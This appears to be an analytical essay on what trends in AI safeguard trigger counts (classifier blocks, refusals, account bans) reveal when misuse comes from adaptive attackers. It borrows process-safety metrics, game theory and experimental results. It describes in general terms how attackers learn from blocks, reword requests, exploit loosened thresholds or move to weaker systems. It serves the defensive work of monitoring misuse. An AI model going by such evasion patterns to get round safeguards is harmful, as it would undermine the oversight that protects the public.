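# Interpreting Trends in Safeguard Triggers When Attackers Adapt

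## What does a count of safeguard triggers measure?

A safeguard trigger is an instance of a protective measure around an AI model acting, for example by blocking a request or sending it to a weaker model. Companies that offer AI models log these triggers, and the trigger count is the number logged in a period such as a week or a quarter. Safety teams, managers and regulators use the count as a sign of how much misuse there is and how well the safeguards work. Trends in the count are hard to interpret because some of the misuse comes from adaptive adversaries, people or groups who observe how a safeguard behaves and change their own behaviour in response.

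A developer's systems might block 10,000 requests as misuse in one quarter and 7,000 in the next. Someone then has to tell the company's board whether that 30 per cent fall is good. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants face a similar question when their emergency shutdown systems and relief valves activate less often, and they usually answer yes. They reason that the plant stayed closer to normal operation, so a disaster became less likely. That answer depends on a formula and on fairly strict rules about what to count.

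### Where the practice comes from

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent review panel and the US Chemical Safety Board each recommended better industry-wide measures of process safety, the branch of safety concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard with some indicators for national public reporting and others for use at single sites. According to API (2024), the industry previously had no standard process safety metric, and some companies judged their process safety by their occupational safety figures. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that nobody can infer from the rate of lost-time injuries whether a process safety problem is developing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national regulator, traces its *Developing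 process safety indicators* to the investigation of a major BP incident at Grangemouth.

The American standard is API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which first appeared in 2010 and reached its third edition in August 2021. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up in 1985, publishes companion guidance with matching definitions, CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). Oil and gas producers have since built their own guidance on the same framework, as IOGP's *Enhancing Process Safety in Upstream Operations* describes. The framework sorts events into four tiers:

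- Tier 1 covers releases of material or energy with serious consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps a worker off the job, or a fire that costs the company $100,000 or more.
- Tier 2 covers releases with lesser consequences, such as a recordable injury or a fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000.
- Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems: events that moved some way towards harm but stopped short of Tier 1 or Tier 2.
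- Tier 4 covers how well staff and managers carry out routine safety work, such as finishing inspections and training on time.

API standardises the definitions of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events and collects reports of them from companies every spring. It lets each company define its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators and does not collect them in its annual survey. A refinery can therefore compare its Tier 3 count with its own past counts, but can hardly compare it with anyone else's. An AI developer's trigger count has the same limit, because the developer chooses its own safeguards and sets their thresholds.

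### Demands on safety systems

API and CCPS both list "demands on safety systems" as a Tier 3 indicator. Lundteigen (2026) defines a demand in *Safety Instrumented Systems* as an event or circumstance in which a hazardous situation requires a response from a safety function. CCPS's examples include a pressure safety valve opening at its set point, a rupture disc (a thin plate that fails before the vessel can) bursting, a high-pressure interlock stopping the reaction in a polyethylene reactor, and a compressor shutting down because the liquid level in the drum ahead of it is too high.

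CCPS also counts the times a safeguard fails to act. A relief valve that stays shut when the pressure passes its set point belongs in Tier 3, provided the consequences stay below the Tier 2 thresholds. For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS tells companies to count every valid signal "whether or not the device actually responds". The industrial count is therefore designed to measure how often the equipment was supposed to act.

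*Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017), a set of slides by a Honeywell safety engineer, uses the example of a vessel that can withstand 5 bar. The ordinary control system holds the pressure at 3 bar. If control fails, an automatic shutdown function closes the inlet at 3.75 bar, and if that fails too, a relief valve opens at 4 bar and sends gas to a flare. Goteti places an action of the shutdown function in Tier 3. If the relief valve opens, the event can rank as Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on how much gas escapes, because two layers have already failed. A single rise in pressure can thus put a demand on the shutdown function and, if that fails, another on the relief valve.

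CCPS treats a large or rising number of near misses, including demands, as a warning that companies should act on before a Tier 2 or Tier 1 event follows. API more modestly describes Tier 3 as a chance to find and correct weaknesses in the barriers. Even at a refinery, both readings need some care. CCPS notes that near-miss reports often go up when a company starts a reporting programme, and considers the early rise a good sign because staff have begun to notice and report more. Reported numbers can also drop because the counting rules change. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting releases of moderate ones in Tier 2. CCPS says this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of corrosive material that escapes. IChemE is more sceptical and says that leading metrics, the ones meant to give early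 warning, are "not predictive of the future".

### The formula behind the industrial reading

The reason to take comfort from a falling count comes from reliability engineering. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, give the frequency of hazardous events as a product of two numbers:

accident frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

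The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safety function does not work when a demand arrives. A fault in an idle device can stay hidden. For example, a valve that seizes in March may go unnoticed until a test or an emergency in October. The chance that the valve has seized grows with the time since the last test, so engineers average it over the interval between tests.

Goteti takes the probability that a relief valve fails on demand, 0.01, from industry handbooks. With one demand a year, the formula gives 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one accident in 100 years. If better process control cuts the demands to one every two years, it gives 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years. Halving the demands halves the risk as long as the 0.01 doesn't change. The method appeals to plant managers partly because it doesn't require any accidents. Explosions at one site are too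 rare to show a trend, but a site with hundreds of safety functions may see enough demands to plot one. Counting demands also helps check the design. Designers assume a demand rate when they specify a safety system, and Hexagon, an industrial software vendor, advises comparing that rate with the actual one because a gap can reveal higher risks than expected.

The simple product applies to low-demand functions, which face no more than about one demand a year. Above that rate, the main international standard, IEC 61508, uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a system with two redundant components at demand rates above and below that threshold. The low-demand formula remained usable as demands became more frequent, but it increasingly overstated the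 risk, because a demand also works as a test. It exposes a broken component before the next scheduled check, so the plant can repair it before the second component fails. They assumed that demands arrive independently, which is reasonable for pressure surges but much less so for people who learn from being blocked.

Goteti's vessel also shows why it matters to count demands rather than actions. Suppose the control system fails once in ten years. The shutdown function fails on about 4.4 per cent of demands and the relief valve on 1 per cent, so the pressure gets past both roughly once in 23,000 years (0.1 × 0.044 × 0.01 per year). If the pressure sensor that feeds the shutdown function breaks, the function can no longer act, and the pressure gets past both once in 1,000 years (0.1 × 1 × 0.01 per year). The demand rate stays the same, but the shutdown function's action count drops to zero.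 If nobody noticed the broken sensor, a manager who counted only actions would report an improvement even though the risk had risen about 23-fold.

### What AI developers count

AI developers have several safeguards whose actions they can count, and they differ in what one unit of the count stands for.

Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Because a refusal is ordinary text in a reply, counting refusals requires a person or another program to read the replies and decide which ones qualify. A vague or partial answer could be classified either way.

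Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read the request, the reply or both and estimate how likely the exchange is to fall into a forbidden category. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or reroutes the request to a weaker model that is less able to help with anything dangerous. Classifiers are the safeguard most like the automatic shutdown function, and their triggers are the easiest to count because software can log each one as it happens.

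Account bans work more slowly, because staff or automated tools look at a pattern across many requests before closing an account. One ban may result from a single alarming conversation or from months of activity, and it may come well after the misuse. Adding bans to blocked requests produces a total with no clear unit.

Repeated tries cause a similar problem. A person whose request triggers a classifier may reword it and trigger the classifier eleven more times, leaving twelve log entries for what most people would call one effort. In process engineering, when an inspector finds several spots where a pressure vessel's wall is too thin, CCPS has the company record one event for the vessel. A developer needs a similar rule, such as counting one event per session or per account, and needs to keep it the same from quarter to quarter.

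The count also needs a denominator. CCPS and API divide Tier 1 and Tier 2 events by the hours that people worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly a year's work for a hundred people, so that large and small sites can be compared. For AI systems the natural denominators are requests, sessions or accounts. If the developer whose blocks fell from 10,000 to 7,000 also handled 30 per cent fewer requests, its trigger rate per request did not change. API says that a statistically valid indicator needs a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data, a normalisation factor and a "relatively consistent reporting pool". The last is probably the hardest for an AI service to meet, because its users can start or stop using it at any time.

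### Demands, attempts and triggers

An attempt is an effort to misuse the system, whether or not anything stops it. Each attempt is a demand on the safeguards, meaning an occasion when they should act. A trigger occurs when a safeguard acts. A false trigger is one with no attempt behind it, such as when a classifier blocks a biology student's question about how a toxin affects nerve cells.

Lundteigen makes the same distinction for industrial systems. Spurious activations, in which an equipment fault triggers an unnecessary shutdown, do not count as demands, and neither do scheduled tests. The AI equivalent of a scheduled test is a seeded test, in which the defender sends a known misuse attempt through the live system to see whether the safeguard responds.

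| Event in an AI system | Counterpart in a plant | Demand? | Trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks a real attempt | The shutdown function acts on real high pressure | Yes | Yes |
| A classifier misses a real attempt | The relief valve stays shut above its set point | Yes | No |
| A classifier blocks a harmless request | A faulty component causes a needless shutdown | No | Yes |
| A classifier blocks a seeded test | The valve closes during a scheduled test | No | Yes, but the developer should log it separately |

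A trigger log can lack the figures the industrial formula needs. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts in a month and the classifier catches 900 of them. Its detection probability, the share of attempts that set it off, is 0.9, and its probability of failure on demand is the remaining 0.1. The classifier also blocks 300 harmless requests, so the developer's log shows 1,200 triggers. In the formula's terms there were 1,000 demands and 100 failures, but neither figure appears in the log. The log has no entries for the 100 missed attempts, which are the part of the month's traffic most likely to have done harm.

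At a plant, a missed demand usually shows up somewhere else. The control room has its own pressure readings, the next layer of protection may act, and someone eventually finds the valve stuck. Lundteigen explains that regulators and standards bodies require safety systems to be sufficiently independent of one another, and that full independence means separate sensors, logic and valves, so one failure need not stop the others from detecting the problem. A classifier, by contrast, detects an attempt and acts on it in the same step, so an attempt it misses looks like any other request in the logs unless a later account review or an outside report reveals it. The developer's 30 per cent fall is therefore a fall in triggers. Estimating the change in attempts would also require the detection probability in both quarters, which a trigger log does not contain.

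## Why does the count behave differently when people cause the demands?

At a plant, it is usually safe to read a fall in demands as a fall in risk, because most demands come from equipment problems such as failed pumps, blocked pipes and faulty control loops. Equipment can't learn how a relief valve works, but a person can learn something about a classifier by using the service and seeing what happens.

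### Three assumptions behind the industrial reading

Anyone who takes comfort from a falling count relies on three assumptions:

- The number of demands does not depend on the safeguard.
- The safeguard's probability of failure on demand stays the same.
- One demand does not inform the next.

At a plant, demands and safeguards are roughly independent, because a weak relief valve does not make the pressure in a vessel rise more often. People, however, can look at a safeguard before they decide whether to challenge it. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses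 the third, and the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. Another attacker, with no idea which attack would work, might copy whichever one the defender considers most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even a random one.

The failure probability is no more stable than the number of demands. A relief valve that fails on one demand in a hundred does so whoever let the pressure rise. A classifier's detection probability is an average over the attempts that people actually make, so it changes when the people or their methods change, even if nobody touches the classifier. Brown and Cox show how misleading such an average can be with an invented record of two types of attack:

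| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against type A. But both groups do better with type B, which has a poor overall record only because unskilled attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If the new defences push skilled attackers from A to B, a larger share of attacks will succeed. Eleven attempts would be weak evidence in practice, but the same thing can happen in any log that combines people of different skill. Brown and Cox point out that an attacker who waits for a good opportunity succeeds more often than one who does not. That attacker also makes fewer attempts, so the defender's log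 gets shorter.

Eisinger and colleagues found that a demand on a shutdown system also tests the system. Only the plant's operators learn from that test. When a person causes the demand, that person can learn from it too, so one demand can influence the next. A blocked user learns that the safeguard reacts to a certain kind of request, and may tell other people. If the safeguard misses the attempt, only the attacker learns anything. Suppose a group triggers the classifier twenty times in January and not at all in February. The February log looks better, but the group may have become more dangerous.

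### Rain and police patrols

Applying the industrial formula to attackers is a case of a more general mistake, which Tsebelis (1989) explains in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* by comparing two everyday decisions. Someone without an umbrella has to decide whether to go out when it might rain. They can take the chance of rain from the forecast, work out the expected payoff of each choice, and pick the higher one. A driver in a hurry has to decide whether to speed when the police might be nearby. The mistake is to treat the driver's decision in the same way, with the chance of meeting a patrol in place of the chance of rain. On that reasoning, a higher fine makes speeding less attractive, so fewer people will speed. Gary Becker reasoned in roughly this way in his 1968 economic theory of crime.

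Tsebelis thinks the method works for rain but not for police. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty requires that the state of the world, such as whether it rains, does not depend on what the decision maker does. Going out does not make rain more likely, but the police turn up more often where people speed, because they are making decisions too. Tsebelis calls the mistake of ignoring this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. A safety team that plugs its trigger count into the demand-rate formula makes the same mistake, because it assumes that attempts do not depend on what the team does.

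### The speeding game

To correct the mistake, Tsebelis models the police as a second player with their own preferences. Each cell below gives the driver's payoff, then the police's.

| | Police enforce | Police do not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Driver speeds | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ |
| Driver obeys the limit | c₁, c₂ | d₁, d₂ |

He assumes that drivers would rather speed if there are no police (b₁ > d₁) and obey the law if there are (c₁ > a₁). He also assumes that the police would rather enforce the law if drivers are breaking it (a₂ > b₂) and would rather not if drivers are obeying it (d₂ > c₂), because enforcement costs money.

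With these preferences the players never settle on one fixed pair of choices. If the police enforce, drivers slow down. Once drivers slow down, the police have no reason to stay. When they leave, drivers speed again, and then the police come back. The only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing what it does, is one where both sides mix their choices. Drivers speed with probability p* and the police enforce with probability q*:

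p* = (d₂ − c₂) / (a₂ − b₂ + d₂ − c₂)

q* = (b₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁ + c₁ − a₁)

The rate of speeding, p*, depends only on the payoffs of the police, and the rate of enforcement, q*, depends only on the payoffs of the drivers. This is because a player mixes two options only when both are equally good for them, and that depends on what the other player does. Drivers therefore have to speed just often enough that the police don't care whether they patrol, and the police have to patrol just often enough that drivers don't care whether they speed.

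The size of the fine changes a₁, the driver's payoff from getting caught. It follows that a higher penalty leaves the rate of violation unchanged and lowers the rate of enforcement, which is Tsebelis's theorem. Drivers slow down at first, but the police then notice that there is less to do and patrol less, and speeding returns to its old level. Tsebelis shows that the same holds for policies that make obeying the law more rewarding. Reducing violations in this game requires changing the payoffs of the police.

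The result does not require perfectly rational players. Tsebelis gets the same equilibrium when each side is unsure of the other's payoffs, and when both sides switch to whatever has been working better. He also gets it when well-organised police face a public whose members each act alone. This last case is probably the closest match to an AI developer and its users.

### A worked case with a human reviewer

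Suppose an AI developer's staff can review an account's conversations and ban it if they find misuse, but they don't have time to review everything. There are 3,000 opportunities, or occasions when someone could attempt misuse and a reviewer could look. An attacker gets −4 if caught, 2 if not caught, and 0 for making no attempt. The developer gets −1 if it reviews, whether or not there was an attempt, −10 if an attempt goes unreviewed, and 0 if there is neither an attempt nor a review.

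The developer loses 1 by reviewing, whatever the review finds. If it skips the review, its expected loss is 10 times the probability of an attempt. The two losses are equal when that probability is p* = 0.1. The attacker gains 2 with probability 1 − q and loses 4 with probability q, so its expected gain and loss are equal when q* = 1/3. At these rates, there are 300 attempts in 3,000 opportunities, and the reviewers catch 100 of them.

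Now the developer doubles the penalty to −8, perhaps by banning every account linked to the offender. If reviewers kept looking at a third of cases, an attempt would be worth (1/3 × −8) + (2/3 × 2) = −4/3, and attackers would stop. Reviewers would then find nothing, and the developer would move some of them to other work. The new balance is q* = 0.2. Attackers still make 300 attempts, but reviewers now catch only 60.

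In the right-hand column, the developer keeps the penalty the same but halves the cost of a review to 0.5, for example by giving its staff better software.

| Per 3,000 opportunities | Starting case | Penalty doubled | Review cost halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Reviews | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Attempts caught | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Attempts missed | 200 | 240 | 100 |
| Developer's total loss | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

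Doubling the penalty doesn't prevent any misuse. The developer does 400 fewer reviews and 40 more attempts get through, so it loses exactly as much from the extra misses as it saves on reviews. Making reviews cheaper halves both the attempts and the misses. But catches fall by 40 per cent when the penalty doubles and by 50 per cent when reviews get cheaper, so someone who saw only the catches would think the two changes had worked about equally well.

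### Where a classifier differs from a patrol

This result depends on the defender deciding, case by case, whether to look. When a classifier runs on every request, there is no such decision. Checking one more request uses very few resources, so the assumption that the police would rather stay at home when nobody is speeding has no direct equivalent.

Suppose a classifier catches a quarter of all attempts, whatever the penalty. At the original penalty, an attempt is worth (0.75 × 2) − (0.25 × 4) = 0.5, so attackers go ahead. At the doubled penalty, it is worth (0.75 × 2) − (0.25 × 8) = −0.5, so they stop. Here the harsher penalty reduces attempts, as Becker's theory predicts, and a fall in triggers would be good news. Like the chance of rain, the classifier's detection probability stays fixed, at least as long as attackers don't change their methods.

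But a blocked request alone is a much smaller penalty than a ban. If the attacker loses only 0.1 when blocked, trying is worthwhile even against a classifier that catches 90 per cent of attempts: (0.1 × 2) − (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.11. The attacker can also learn from the block and try again. Tsebelis's game leaves this out, because a driver who gets a ticket does not learn how to get past the next patrol.

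The game also returns, more slowly, when people at the developer adjust the classifier. In the last section's example, the classifier caught 900 attempts in a month and produced 300 false triggers. If misuse drops sharply and it catches only 90 attempts the next month, it will probably still produce about 300 false triggers, because harmless users haven't changed. More than three quarters of its triggers will then be mistakes, and staff who handle customer complaints will ask, with good reason, for a looser threshold. If they get it, misuse becomes more attractive again. This is Tsebelis's cycle, with the threshold in place of the number of patrols.

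### Objections to the game

The year after the article appeared, the same journal published *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), which contains two replies and a response from Tsebelis. William Bianco objected that a one-off game is the wrong model because the police and the public meet repeatedly. In a repeated game, they could reach an understanding in which the public obeys the law as long as the police don't patrol. Both would gain, since the public avoids fines and the police save the cost of patrols. A higher penalty makes this understanding easier to sustain, so it can reduce crime after all.

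Tsebelis defended his original analysis and considered deals of this kind unrealistic. Rauhut and Junker (2009), two sociologists who later tested the game, side with him in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. They think such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police officers. The deals seem even less plausible on an AI service that strangers can join with a new account. Bianco was still right that repetition matters, but in the AI case it matters mostly because attackers use the early rounds to learn.

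Peter Ordeshook argued that a proper model needs more than two players, and he accused Tsebelis of technical errors. The first objection has some force here, because an AI developer's decisions also affect harmless users, who put up with false triggers, and attackers can choose among several developers. In 1989 Tsebelis had tried to extend his result to games with many kinds of crime, but still with only two players. He also claimed that any two-player game without an equilibrium in fixed choices has exactly one in mixed choices, which is too strong. For example, if the players can choose between two copies of the speeding game, and both do very badly when they choose different copies, each copy has its own mixed equilibrium. The result for the simple speeding game does not depend on this claim.

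Tsebelis's evidence from real crime is weak. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which Daniel Nagin found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. Tsebelis takes this as indirect support for his theorem, which predicts that penalties have no effect. But we would also expect inconclusive findings if the data were poor, and Rauhut and Junker list later field studies on both sides.

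### What happened in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker ran the game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them, the "inspectees", could then steal from each other, with the thief gaining 5 points and the victim losing 10. The rest were inspectors, each assigned to one inspectee. An inspector could spend 5 points to check whether that person had stolen, and received 10 points if they had. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in the low-penalty rounds and 25 in the high-penalty rounds. Everyone played 15 rounds at each penalty with randomly changing partners. Half of the sessions started with the low penalty and half with the high penalty.

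For these payoffs, the theory predicts a theft rate of 50 per cent at both penalties, with inspectors checking 83 per cent of the time when the penalty is low and 20 per cent when it is high. The observed figures below are the ranges for the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
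| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the penalty went up, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than the theory requires. Thieves also stole less, which the theory rules out. In an early analysis of the same experiment, *Crime and Punishment*, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the higher penalty cut theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) gives a fuller account and adds that people learn only slowly in this kind of situation. All three publications use the same 196 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

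Rauhut and Junker tried to explain the gap with computer simulations in which each player's decision was partly rational and partly random. On average, simulated players with no randomness behaved as the theory predicts. The simulation came closest to the human results when about half of each decision was random. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment reduces crime because people are not strategic enough to cancel its effect.

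Multiplying the midpoints of the observed ranges gives a rough catch rate. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, theft was about 34 per cent lower under the high penalty, while catches were about 55 per cent lower. In the other sessions, theft was about 29 per cent lower and catches about 41 per cent lower. The harsher penalty did reduce theft, but someone who looked only at catches would have thought it worked much better than it did, because inspectors were also checking less.

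*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people that changed the inspectors' rewards instead. When inspectors earned more for catching thieves, theft fell, as the theory predicts. Inspections also rose, although the theory predicts no change in them. The experiments therefore suggest that each side responds to its own incentives as well as the other's. The participants were students with no experience of crime, and the sums of money were small, so the percentages should not be applied to an organised group that has spent months trying to misuse an AI system and is probably more strategic.

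### The dispute over terrorism risk

The US government faced the same question when it tried to estimate the risk of terrorism with a method engineers had developed for things like reactor accidents. For its 2006 assessment of biological threats, the Department of Homeland Security used an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches into what could happen next, with a probability on each branch. The department's tree had stages for how often a terrorist group would begin an attack and whether it would attack more than once.

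*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a 2008 report by a National Research Council committee, criticised the department for representing terrorists' deliberate choices as random events and for setting the probabilities of those choices without regard to how much damage each would do. Terrorists pick methods and targets that are likely to have the effect they want. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

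The committee recommended keeping event trees but adding models in which terrorists choose. One option was to turn the branches for terrorists' choices into decisions, so that the model selects the option with the most expected damage. Another was a three-step optimisation in which the defender makes investments that the attacker can see, the attacker picks the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender limits the damage with what it has bought. The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, but warned that this reveals weaknesses without showing which defences are worth the money. It accepted that perhaps none of its proposed models would be sufficient alone.

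Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010. As Brown and Cox quote them, they called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They calculated these with a formula much like the one for plants:

risk = probability of attack × probability that an attack succeeds × consequences

Their main argument was that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack or a burst pipe. This argument has some merit, since people put sensible odds on elections and chess games, whose outcomes depend on human choices.

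Brown and Cox wrote their 2011 article as a reply. Gerald Brown had also helped write the three-step model in the committee's report, so the two critiques are not entirely independent. In the article's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

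A conventional analysis can recommend the worse defence because it leaves out what the attacker will learn. Here it predicts that the attacker will choose B, and recommends putting all the protection there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 60 per cent chance that it would and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Heavy protection against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000.

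If the attacker's research can only shift the odds a little, protecting B alone remains the right choice, and Brown and Cox acknowledge that the conventional analysis is not always wrong. They also accept that analysts could model the attacker's research. When analysts don't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst possible result is least bad. This cautious rule can waste resources if the real attackers turn out to be less capable than it assumes.

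I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. A developer can reasonably forecast about 300 attempts next month, and Ezell and colleagues are right that this doesn't require a model of each attacker. But the forecast is only good while the safeguards and the attackers' knowledge stay roughly the same. A safety team usually looks at the trend in triggers because it has changed something and wants to know whether the change worked, and Brown and Cox's objection applies to that use.

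### A difference of degree

People who run plants react to safety systems, so Brown and Cox's claim that engineered systems do not respond to estimates of their own risk holds for valves and pumps but not for a whole plant. An operator who knows that an automatic shutdown will stop a tank from overfilling may watch the level less closely, which would make the shutdown system act more often. If a shutdown system interrupts production too often, staff may be tempted to switch it off, and the count then falls even though the plant is less safe. In both cases the number of demands or triggers depends on the safeguard, so the industrial reading fails in a small way. Unlike attackers, operators are not trying to cause an explosion, so they have no reason to search for the failures that would do the most damage.

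Much misuse of AI systems is probably not strategic. Someone asks for something harmful out of anger or curiosity, gets blocked, and drops the idea. These people do not study the classifier, and new ones turn up at a fairly steady rate whatever the developer does. The industrial reading works reasonably well for this kind of misuse.

A trigger log records requests from both kinds of people, and the impulsive ones can easily outnumber the rest. Suppose that 9,500 of a developer's 10,000 blocked requests come from impulsive users and 500 come from organised groups. If all those groups learn to avoid the classifier, the count falls by 5 per cent, which could look like ordinary variation between quarters.

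## Can the count alone show why it fell?

The count alone can't show why it fell. It includes both real catches and false alarms, and the number of real catches depends on how many people attempt misuse and how many of them the safeguard detects. The same fall can therefore come from changes that halve misuse or from changes that more than double it.

### Five ways to lose 3,000 triggers

Take the developer whose blocks fell from 10,000 in one quarter to 7,000 in the next, and suppose that a single classifier produced all of them. Its trigger count is

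N = F + A × d

where N is the trigger count, F is the number of false triggers, A is the number of attempts that reach the classifier, and d is its detection probability. The classifier misses the remaining attempts, so the number that succeed is

S = A × (1 − d)

This counts every attempt the safeguard misses as a success, which overstates the harm somewhat, because the model itself may still refuse or give a useless answer.

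Developers usually call false triggers "false positives" and missed attempts "false negatives". Anthropic says it tuned the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to avoid both.

Suppose that in the first quarter the classifier detected 75 per cent of 8,000 attempts, catching 6,000 and missing 2,000. It also produced 4,000 false triggers, so the log showed 10,000 triggers. Each of the changes below would reduce the count to 7,000.

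| What changed | False triggers (F) | Attempts reaching the classifier (A) | Detection probability (d) | Triggers (N) | Successful attempts, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first quarter) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.75 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| The classifier blocks fewer harmless requests | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.75 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Half the attackers give up | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
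| Account bans stop half the attempts earlier | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Half the attackers move to a system with d = 0.25 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| The classifier detects half as many attempts | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.375 | 7,000 | 5,000 |

If the classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, ordinary users benefit and misuse stays the same. If half the attackers give up, misuse halves. It also halves if account bans stop half the attackers before they reach the classifier, but those people are still trying, and their attempts would reach it again if the bans stopped.

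If half the attackers move elsewhere, 1,000 attempts succeed on the developer's own system and 3,000 on the other one. The developer's own figures are the same as if those attackers had given up, but total misuse has doubled. If instead the classifier gets worse at detecting misuse, successful attempts rise from 2,000 to 5,000. So a 30 per cent fall in triggers could mean anything from half as much misuse to two and a half times as much.

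Three of the rows differ only in the last column. Even a developer that knew F, A and d for its own classifier could not tell from them whether the missing 4,000 attempts had stopped, been blocked by bans or moved to a competitor. It would also have to check its ban records and activity on systems it doesn't control.

Social media companies' counts of removed posts depend just as much on the stage at which they count. According to *Content actioned*, Meta's page on how it counts enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram, the figures leave out posts and accounts that Meta blocks at creation. Including them would probably add millions a day to the totals for spam and fake accounts. If Meta moved some enforcement from removal to blocking, its published count would fall even though it was stopping just as much.

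### One number, three unknowns

The developer can read N from its log, but not F, A or d. A shopkeeper who knows only the day's takings likewise cannot work out how many customers came or how much each one spent. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this problem, because it is not caused by noisy or scarce data.

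Several of the changes in the table can also happen at once and cancel out. If attempts rise to 12,000 while the detection probability falls to 0.5, the classifier still catches 6,000 and the count stays at 10,000, even though successful attempts have tripled.

A longer series doesn't solve the problem either, because each quarter adds three unknowns but only one count. Dividing the count by the number of requests helps when traffic changes, but it only turns F and A into rates, so there are still three unknowns per quarter.

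If an analyst assumes that F and d were the same in both quarters, the whole fall of 3,000 came from fewer attempts. Since d can't be greater than 1, at least 3,000 fewer attempts must have reached the classifier. But this assumption, which holds for pressure surges, doesn't hold for people who learn, and the log would look the same whether or not it was true.

Ecologists face the same problem because they often have records of where people saw an animal but not of where people looked and saw nothing. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) shows that different true populations, combined with different levels of observation, can give identical patterns of sightings, so an analyst can't tell them apart from such records alone, "no matter how much data we collect". The paper also cites Fithian and Hastie's result that one popular statistical model, which appears to estimate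 the total population, always gives the number of records in the data set as its best estimate. A safety team that fits an elaborate model to its trigger log could likewise get back the trigger count and mistake it for an estimate of attempts.

Ecologists can sometimes use counts to estimate relative abundance, meaning whether there are more animals in one place or year than in another, but only if they adjust for differences in how easy the animals are to see. In *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018) advise anyone who needs absolute numbers to collect extra data to help estimate the detection probability. For a classifier, the main thing to adjust for would be the attackers' skill, which a trigger log does not record.

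### What the log can still establish

False triggers are the easiest of the three unknowns to estimate, because each one is in the log. Staff can read a random sample of the triggering requests and judge how many were harmless. In the example, if the fall came from fewer false triggers, 14 per cent of the 7,000 triggers in the second quarter are false. Otherwise, 4,000 are false, or 57 per cent. A sample of 200 would easily distinguish these cases, since its margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Some requests will be hard to judge, but reviewers can get a lower bound on the number of detected attempts by counting only the clear cases of misuse.

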